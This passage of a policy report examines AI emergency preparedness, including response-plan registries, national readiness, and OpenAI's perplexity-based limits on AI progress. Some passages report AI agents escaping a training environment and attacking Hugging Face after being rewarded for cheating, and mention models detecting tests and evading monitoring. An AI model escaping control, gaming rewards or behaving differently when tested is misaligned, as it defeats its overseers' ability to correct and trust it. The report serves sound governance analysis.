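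Other problems would appear only when staff read many plans together. If twelve water companies all intended to call the same emergency contractor, and the contractor had four teams, an attack on all twelve at once would leave eight without help. The staff might also find that nobody had a plan for servers in a third country.

### Bonds, false alarms and secrecy

Companies could file impressive plans that they don't intend to follow. Economists call promises that companies lose nothing by making "cheap talk." Mengesha suggests bonds because a time stamp makes a broken promise easier to prove but doesn't make the company keep it.

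The size of the bond affects how likely an attack must be before a cloud company has a financial reason to disconnect a customer. Suppose that disconnection costs the company $2 million and prevents $50 million in damage to the public if the attack is real. Disconnection is worthwhile for society if the chance of a real attack is above 4% (2 ÷ 50). A company that bears none of the damage has no financial reason to act. If it would certainly lose a $20 million bond for ignoring a real attack, it has a financial reason to act when the chance is above 10% (2 ÷ 20). Only a $50 million bond would lower that threshold to society's 4%. Smaller companies might need insurance to cover so large a sum.

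A company that chooses the trigger for its own bond can protect its money by picking one that almost nothing would meet, much as California's fines encourage vague safety frameworks. The panel would therefore have to set minimum triggers as well as score the plans.

Unannounced drills would test whether a company can do what it has promised. A drill in June might have exposed how slowly OpenAI would respond to its alert of 19 July, without consequences for anyone else.

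Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to make the triggers less sensitive, while triggers that are too hard to set off let harm build up unnoticed. One solution is to match the action to the evidence. After a single suspicious report, the cloud company could save its logs and call the customer, steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse. It would disconnect the server only after a second, independent sign.

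Secrecy is harder to deal with, because an attacker who obtained a full set of filings would learn who responds, how quickly and to what evidence. Mengesha would make the scenarios widely available but restrict the plans to the organisations that need them. Even so, the registry would be an attractive target for hackers. Governments and companies also hide their abilities from rivals, so Mengesha does not expect a worldwide registry soon. The first ones could cover a single country, a single industry or a pair of allies such as Britain and the United States. If they used compatible procedures, they could join up later.

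Lawsuits could discourage companies from filing response plans and from acting on them. A hospital might sue a cloud company that disconnected it by mistake, and a prosecutor might use an old filing against a developer, as California did with OpenAI's research. Legislators could protect companies that follow a reviewed plan in good faith, but leave them liable for carelessness that allowed the attack.

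### Precedents from health, nuclear safety and infrastructure

Mengesha draws on three systems that assign duties before an emergency.

| System | What it does | Where the comparison with AI breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Governments must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it | Laboratories can identify a virus, but an attack by AI agents may look like ordinary hacking, and private companies have most of the evidence |
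| International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale | Officials rate events from 0 to 7, so that people in every country understand the severity | Regulators know where the reactors are and can measure radiation, but nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model |
| US Sector Risk Management Agencies | One federal agency leads for each type of infrastructure and keeps in regular contact with its owners and operators | The same agents can attack water, banking and hospitals at once |

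The health rules are the closest model for the two-country attack, because they oblige governments to share bad news before they are sure of it. But a duty to notify does not guarantee a quick response. WHO learned of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until August. Mengesha adds that countries are less able to carry out the rules than their formal commitments suggest. For AI, it is not even settled who has the authority to declare an emergency. In the essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian worker asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, and who would speak to the public if false messages were flooding their feeds.

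A common severity scale would save time in the first hours of an incident. Britain has one for cyber incidents, and its top three categories count as "nationally significant". According to POST, the British Parliament's science office, the National Cyber Security Centre put 204 of 429 incidents in those categories in its 2025 review. Ministers couldn't use a label that covers nearly half of all incidents to decide which one to deal with first, so they would have to rely on the top category, "national cyber emergency".

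Scales based on damage also work badly for AI. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself. The model has hurt nobody yet, and nobody knows whether it will. The nuclear scale partly solves this problem, because officials can use it to rate an event in which safety barriers failed but no radiation escaped. An AI scale could rate near misses the same way, by how many safeguards failed.

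The American sector agencies have an advantage because their staff already know the people who run the pumps and power stations. CISA leads for several sectors, including information technology. Yet the White House left it out of its new AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

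All three systems developed over decades and improved after disasters. AI incidents may move too fast and do too much damage for governments to learn that way. Mengesha concludes that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. This argument is persuasive for exercises and contact lists, which do little harm if they turn out badly. It is less persuasive for bonds and lighter regulation, because a badly designed reward could leave the public less protected than before. Nobody has tested the registry yet.

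### An assessment of 24 countries

The broadest comparison of national readiness is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 with a data cutoff of 31 August. The report looked for 130 specific facts about each of 24 countries, such as whether an emergency plan covers AI. It grouped these facts into 22 indicators across six dimensions and rated each indicator from S (the best) to D. A rating of S or A counts as a "relatively stable" arrangement.

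| Dimension | A stronger result (share rated S or A) | A weaker result (share rated S or A) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting standards: about two-thirds | Laws and policies: more than half |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half | Control over deployment: about one-fifth |
| Verification and compliance | Independent checks: over 40% | Reporting of incidents and near misses: about one-quarter |
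| Monitoring, warning and response | Spotting risks: about two-thirds | Emergency response and recovery: around 40% |
| Accountability | Control of AI agents: around one-third | Clear division of responsibility: about one-quarter |
| International coordination | Membership of international bodies: more than half | Cross-border warnings and exercises: under 30% |

Countries appear to have made more progress on standards and meetings than on preparing for emergencies. Only about six of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents, about ten for responding to them, and at most seven for warning other countries and practising with them. High-income countries did better overall.

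The criteria make some of these results look better than they are. A country can earn an A for emergency response without ever holding an exercise, if it has a plan that covers AI, a way to coordinate its agencies and experience of one real incident. It can even earn an S for incident reporting without requiring anyone to report near misses, so a warning like the message board at OpenAI could go unreported in a top-rated country.

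Other features of the method make countries look less prepared. The researchers used only public information and recorded a "no" when they found no evidence, although governments often keep emergency plans secret. They also ignored general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI. In the water attack, NCSC and the utilities would rely mostly on their ordinary plans for cyberattacks, which the researchers didn't count.

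The assessment also comes largely from Chinese institutions. Its writing group came from the conference and three Chinese institutions: Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. China is one of the countries assessed, and contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom. But one co-lead works at the University of Cambridge, and several European experts contributed. Some criteria may favour China's approach. For example, a country can't get above a C for keeping track of AI systems unless it has a scheme for registering them, as China does. But the researchers published their criteria, and their finding that incident reporting is weak fits the evidence from California and the EU.

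### Plans and exercises in Britain, the United States and China

Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent British think tank, on Britain's readiness for AI security incidents. The think tank feared that ministers would try to use emergency powers and find that they didn't work. Its 34 proposals included powers to make technology companies share information and to withdraw access to models. It also wanted compulsory reporting of serious incidents and regular exercises for officials.

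Just over a year later, the government started on parts of this agenda. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that NCSC and UK AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are used to. Officials will also look at how companies could report near misses, and may strengthen a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to cover loss of control. All of this is still being planned, and the details are undecided.

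In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called Britain seriously underprepared for the risks it faces in general, not only those from AI. The committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) recommends a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, and regular stress tests across industries. Those tests would help with the water attack whether or not AI was behind it.

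American agencies have published more detailed advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with CAISSI (formerly CAISI), sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include securing the monitors, shutting down unwanted activity, and telling the government and anyone affected. Another is to verify containment before restarting, which OpenAI failed to do on 7 July. But the document defines a control incident as one in which nobody instructed the agents to misbehave. That definition covers the break-in at Hugging Face but not the water attack, in which a criminal instructs the agents.

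In December, CISA issued guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents more quickly (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). A month earlier, it had told its staff what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). In testimony to two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*) argues that Congress also needs to strengthen the institutions that would have to respond.

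In July 2026, members of Congress practised responding to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The World Internet Conference points to Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which WHO and several countries practised sharing information and moving staff during a disease outbreak. National AI institutes held a joint exercise in July 2025, but it tested AI agents rather than emergency plans. To prepare for the water attack, politicians, cyber agencies, AI developers, cloud companies and utilities would need to practise together.

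In the chair's statement from its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, China called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for international mechanisms to manage crises. That month, 29 countries agreed in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe AI. The organization could give China and other members a place to agree on contacts and deadlines. But a shared call for crisis management doesn't settle whom a Chinese cloud company should contact in an emergency, or whether it may answer a foreign request.

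### Who would have to act

Each AI developer can already write a response plan, hold unannounced drills and give staff on duty the authority to stop a test. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that developers and governments foster a strong safety culture. A developer that neglects these basics is responsible for the shortfall, because none of them depends on its rivals.

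A registry of response plans is different because a plan is most useful when others can compare it with their own. The first company to file would expose its plan to scrutiny and learn nothing about anyone else's. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten would raise the number of possible comparisons between pairs of plans from ten to 45. Companies could set up a small registry themselves, but they couldn't make utilities or government agencies join, and they couldn't protect one another from lawsuits or authorise requests across borders.

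Britain and the United States could start with the water industry alone. A pilot with NCSC, CISA, two AI developers, a cloud company and a dozen water companies would be large enough to show whether they were all relying on the same contractor.

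## Agreements among the companies on pace and information

The leading American developers have already agreed to warn one another about some dangers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Some of their leaders now want a much harder agreement, to slow down together.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

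In 2025 all six members signed an agreement to exchange information on flaws in models' safeguards (such as a new jailbreak), attempts to misuse or attack models, and dangerous abilities discovered in models. The members keep these exchanges confidential, which hides useful details from attackers but also prevents outsiders from knowing how often members warn one another or whether anyone acts on the warnings.

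The Frontier Model Forum does publish advice on methods. One of its technical reports describes simulated biological attacks in which some novices get a model's help and others work without it, much like the trial by Hong and colleagues. Any developer can copy such methods for free.

xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign the 2025 agreement, and neither did Hugging Face. The Forum's exchanges were therefore of little use to Hugging Face in July, when it needed to find out whose agents had attacked it. The members could set up an emergency contact for victims without any new law and at little cost, though it wouldn't reach developers outside the Forum.

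### How competition law limits agreements

Companies that warn each other about jailbreaks face few problems under competition law, because the warnings don't affect prices or release dates. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised in 2014 that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law, and Congress passed an exemption for such sharing the next year.

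An agreement to delay new models is much riskier legally. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts treat some deals between rivals to limit output as illegal whatever the reason. The EU's competition rules specifically mention agreements that limit "technical development".

A good motive may not protect an agreement among AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an American engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. A court might treat AI developers differently from the carmakers because they would be holding back a technology that may endanger the public rather than one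 that protects it, but few companies would want to be the first to test this in court.

Encouragement from officials doesn't exempt an agreement among companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that the government had known about and approved their scheme to support prices. The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September therefore doesn't by itself protect an agreement on pace.

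Each company could announce its own limit without promising anything to the others, although a court might infer an agreement from a series of public signals. Companies could also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but the answer wouldn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement made under government supervision. The government used the act to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the act is meant to increase production for national defence, so using it to slow AI would be hard to justify.

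A narrow antitrust exemption from Congress would be clearer. It could let developers agree on safety limits and pauses but not on prices, customers or wages. It could also require officials to attend the meetings, and expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. If a regulator set the limit instead, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, because each company would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal with its rivals.

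### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Rivals may lawfully petition a government together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that the signers want the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that they urge the government to support an international framework for this. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their main concern is automated AI development, in which models do the research that improves their successors.

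*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the first day's list, which has 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. By early August the total was 1,324. The signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines, and included Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) also names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signers.

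They signed as individuals, so the list doesn't commit any company to anything. OpenAI let its staff sign, and Altman told reporters that the company had also helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. A week later, Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement but asked for more than the signers had, calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in his office's press release, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

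### Why a company may not slow down alone

Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either pace (slow down until safeguards are ready) or race. The numbers below are invented and represent each company's profit minus its share of the damage from accidents.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
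| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 6 by racing and 4 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paced.

As with the five firms and their shared safeguard, a penalty changes this only if its expected value exceeds the gain from racing, which is 2 here. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a company that races, and a company they catch loses 5, the expected penalty is 4 and both companies prefer to pace. If the chance is only 30%, the expected penalty is 1.5 and both go back to racing.

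Verification can also work without a fine if it is fast. Suppose the numbers in the table are for three months, and each company will pace only as long as the other does. A company that cheats gains an extra 2 in the first three months. If its rival finds out at that point and starts racing too, the cheater gets 2 in each later period instead of 4, so it loses its gain within another three months and is worse off from then on. If the rival takes a year to find out, the cheater gains an extra 8, which would take another year to lose. By then its models might be speeding up its research so much that the rival could never catch up.

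A company that pauses briefly probably loses less than the table shows. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August and remained one of the leading developers. The table is more accurate for long pauses, which is one reason companies have weakened their promises to pause even if their competitors don't.

### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but that developers should limit how capable it becomes relative to people.

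*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman have proposed such limits for AI companies. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it crossed each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that companies have to share the rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. They cite OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, which they say came "at a real competitive cost".

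The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that didn't. They describe the outcome in the table where both companies pace, but not the inspections or penalties that would bring it about.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a yardstick. Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own scores, although they give competitors a clearer view of the company's progress.

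Developers train a language model in two main stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next fragment, usually a word or part of one. Perplexity measures only how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

Suppose a model gives the correct fragment a probability of ½ at one point in a text and ⅛ at the next. The product is 1/16, and its square root is ¼. The model has done as well as one that gave the correct fragment a one-in-four chance both times, so its perplexity is 4. Researchers often quote the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here. Lower perplexity and loss are better.

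The losses in the next table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns follow from the losses, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
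| The range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The typical probability rises by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced new mathematics. Small differences in loss can therefore matter a great deal, and loss can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

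Perplexity has advantages as a yardstick. A company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, considered perplexity much better than computing power for this reason. California's law uses a computing threshold, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it.

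### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's own loss curve in reply. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and loss an excellent research tool, but he found three problems with using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) cites an example from Kaplan's article in which GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

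OpenAI's history supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would hardly have slowed OpenAI during that time.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure this loophole by comparing open-weight models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's index of ability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of closed models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, so that a year's improvement would take about 23 months. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers directly, because developers under a limit would put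 more effort into reinforcement learning, which would reduce the slowdown.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as strong. A company could, for example, leave out some of the code that resembles the test and teach the missing skills through reinforcement learning.

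He also fears that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the riskier stage of training. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models earn rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI's experience in July also suggests a link between flawed training and incidents, since it had sometimes rewarded models for cheating before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

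These objections rule out a limit on loss alone. But Pachocki proposed using loss along with other measurements, so he and Kaplan disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those measures track the danger more directly but are harder to measure precisely. For example, METR's estimates of the speedup at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. It would make sense to use loss as an early warning and the other measures to decide whether a company may continue.

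### What inspectors would have to check

At present nobody can use the two companies' figures to tell which is ahead. Each company tests its models on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) emphasises. Models also divide text into fragments differently. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 fragments and has a loss of 0.80 per fragment, or 250 × 0.80 = 200 in total. Another splits the same passage into 200 fragments and has a loss of 0.95 per fragment, or 190 in total. The second model predicted the passage better, even though its loss per fragment is higher. Inspectors could make the figures comparable by testing every model on the same text and calculating the loss per character.

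| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How well each pretrained model predicts text | Test all of them on the same new text, written after their training ended | A company could train its model to do badly on that kind of text |
| Whether the company has declared all its models | Compare its training records with its chips and electricity use | Better methods need fewer chips, so a secret run is easier to hide |
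| What reinforcement learning has added | Test the finished model and study how staff use it | The model may detect the tests |
| Whether training stopped at the limit | Station assessors at the company and give them the training logs | The company could withdraw their access |

METR already has staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could start with a common test at those two companies. Kaplan's article raises the idea of using embedded evaluators, while OpenAI's proposal doesn't name an outside checker. But METR works at both companies by invitation, so a company that crossed a limit could send METR's staff away before anyone confirmed that training had stopped.

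The inspectors would also need to work quickly. If a company could train a model past the limit in three months, an annual visit would usually come too late.

### Developers who stay outside

A limit on pace that covered only OpenAI and Anthropic would slow the two companies most willing to discuss one. Other companies could overtake them, and criminals could use those companies' models. A limit on every American company would still leave out the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models.

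UK AISI put open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If the gap is six months in general, open-weight models would catch up in six months if the closed developers stopped completely and the open-weight developers continued at their usual speed. If a perplexity limit only slowed the closed developers to 52% of their usual speed, the gap would shrink by 0.48 months each month and close in about twelve and a half months. In practice, the open-weight developers might slow down too, because they learn from the closed developers' published methods and, in some cases, train on the outputs of closed models, which is known as distillation.

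Once the gap closed, the limit would protect the public only if the open-weight developers joined. They would be easier to inspect in some ways, because anyone who downloads a pretrained model can measure its perplexity, which is how Ivanov made his estimate. But inspectors would need access before release, since a developer can't recall a released model that turns out to be over the limit.

The companies disagree about how to treat open-weight models. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a July open letter defending open weights. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated banning them, but called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Amodei also warned of authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. That fear makes Chinese participation essential to an agreement, but also makes an agreement harder to reach. An American government that shares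 Amodei's fear won't accept a limit unless it can verify China's compliance, and China would want the same assurance about American companies.

Neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors examine its best models, so they could begin with something less intrusive. Each government could test its own developers' models on text that the other supplied after training had ended, and the two could exchange the results, along with records of large training runs. A government could still lie on its companies' behalf, so both would also want independent evidence, such as satellite images of data centres and chip purchase figures.

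Countries could also penalize those that don't join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Advanced chips are the obvious equivalent for AI. But the United States already restricts their sale to China, so it might achieve more by offering to relax those restrictions in return for inspections.

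In September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. There is also some public pressure. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI. China has called for early warning and crisis management, but a shared interest in warnings falls far short of agreeing on limits. A promise by both governments to report escapes like the one in July would be easier to negotiate than limits and would give each some practice checking the other's reports.

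### Whether the leading companies would benefit

Critics suspect that the companies want rules that keep out competitors, or that warnings about powerful AI are a form of advertising. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, rejects both charges in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He writes that every signer he knows is sincere, and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the danger were real.

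His testimony is useful evidence about his colleagues, and the 267 anonymous signers clearly weren't seeking publicity. The testimony is weaker evidence about their employers, because employees may sincerely want a slowdown while executives prefer the version that suits their company, and OpenAI helped write the text.

A rule's design determines whether it would protect the leading companies. A limit on models' abilities affects the most advanced companies first and gives the others time to catch up, so it is a poor way to keep out competitors. Expensive audits and licences keep competitors out more effectively because large companies can afford them more easily than new ones. Exempting developers whose models are well below the limit would remove most of that advantage. An antitrust exemption would also be valuable to companies that wanted to delay expensive training for business reasons,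 so officials should attend the companies' meetings and publish any agreements.

Companies could also act in their own interest when choosing which measure to limit. A limit on loss would favour companies that rely on reinforcement learning, and a limit on overall ability would favour companies whose models do badly on the chosen tests. OpenAI and Anthropic prefer different measures, and without comparable scores outsiders can't tell which company would have to stop first under either one.

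Both companies could reduce some of the suspicion without waiting for a treaty. Each has given up a little secrecy by publishing its loss curve, and each could let METR run its models on the same text and publish the results. OpenAI could also name the loss at which it would stop if its main rivals did the same. It would lose almost nothing by offering this if they refused, although its lawyers would probably want the Justice Department's approval first.
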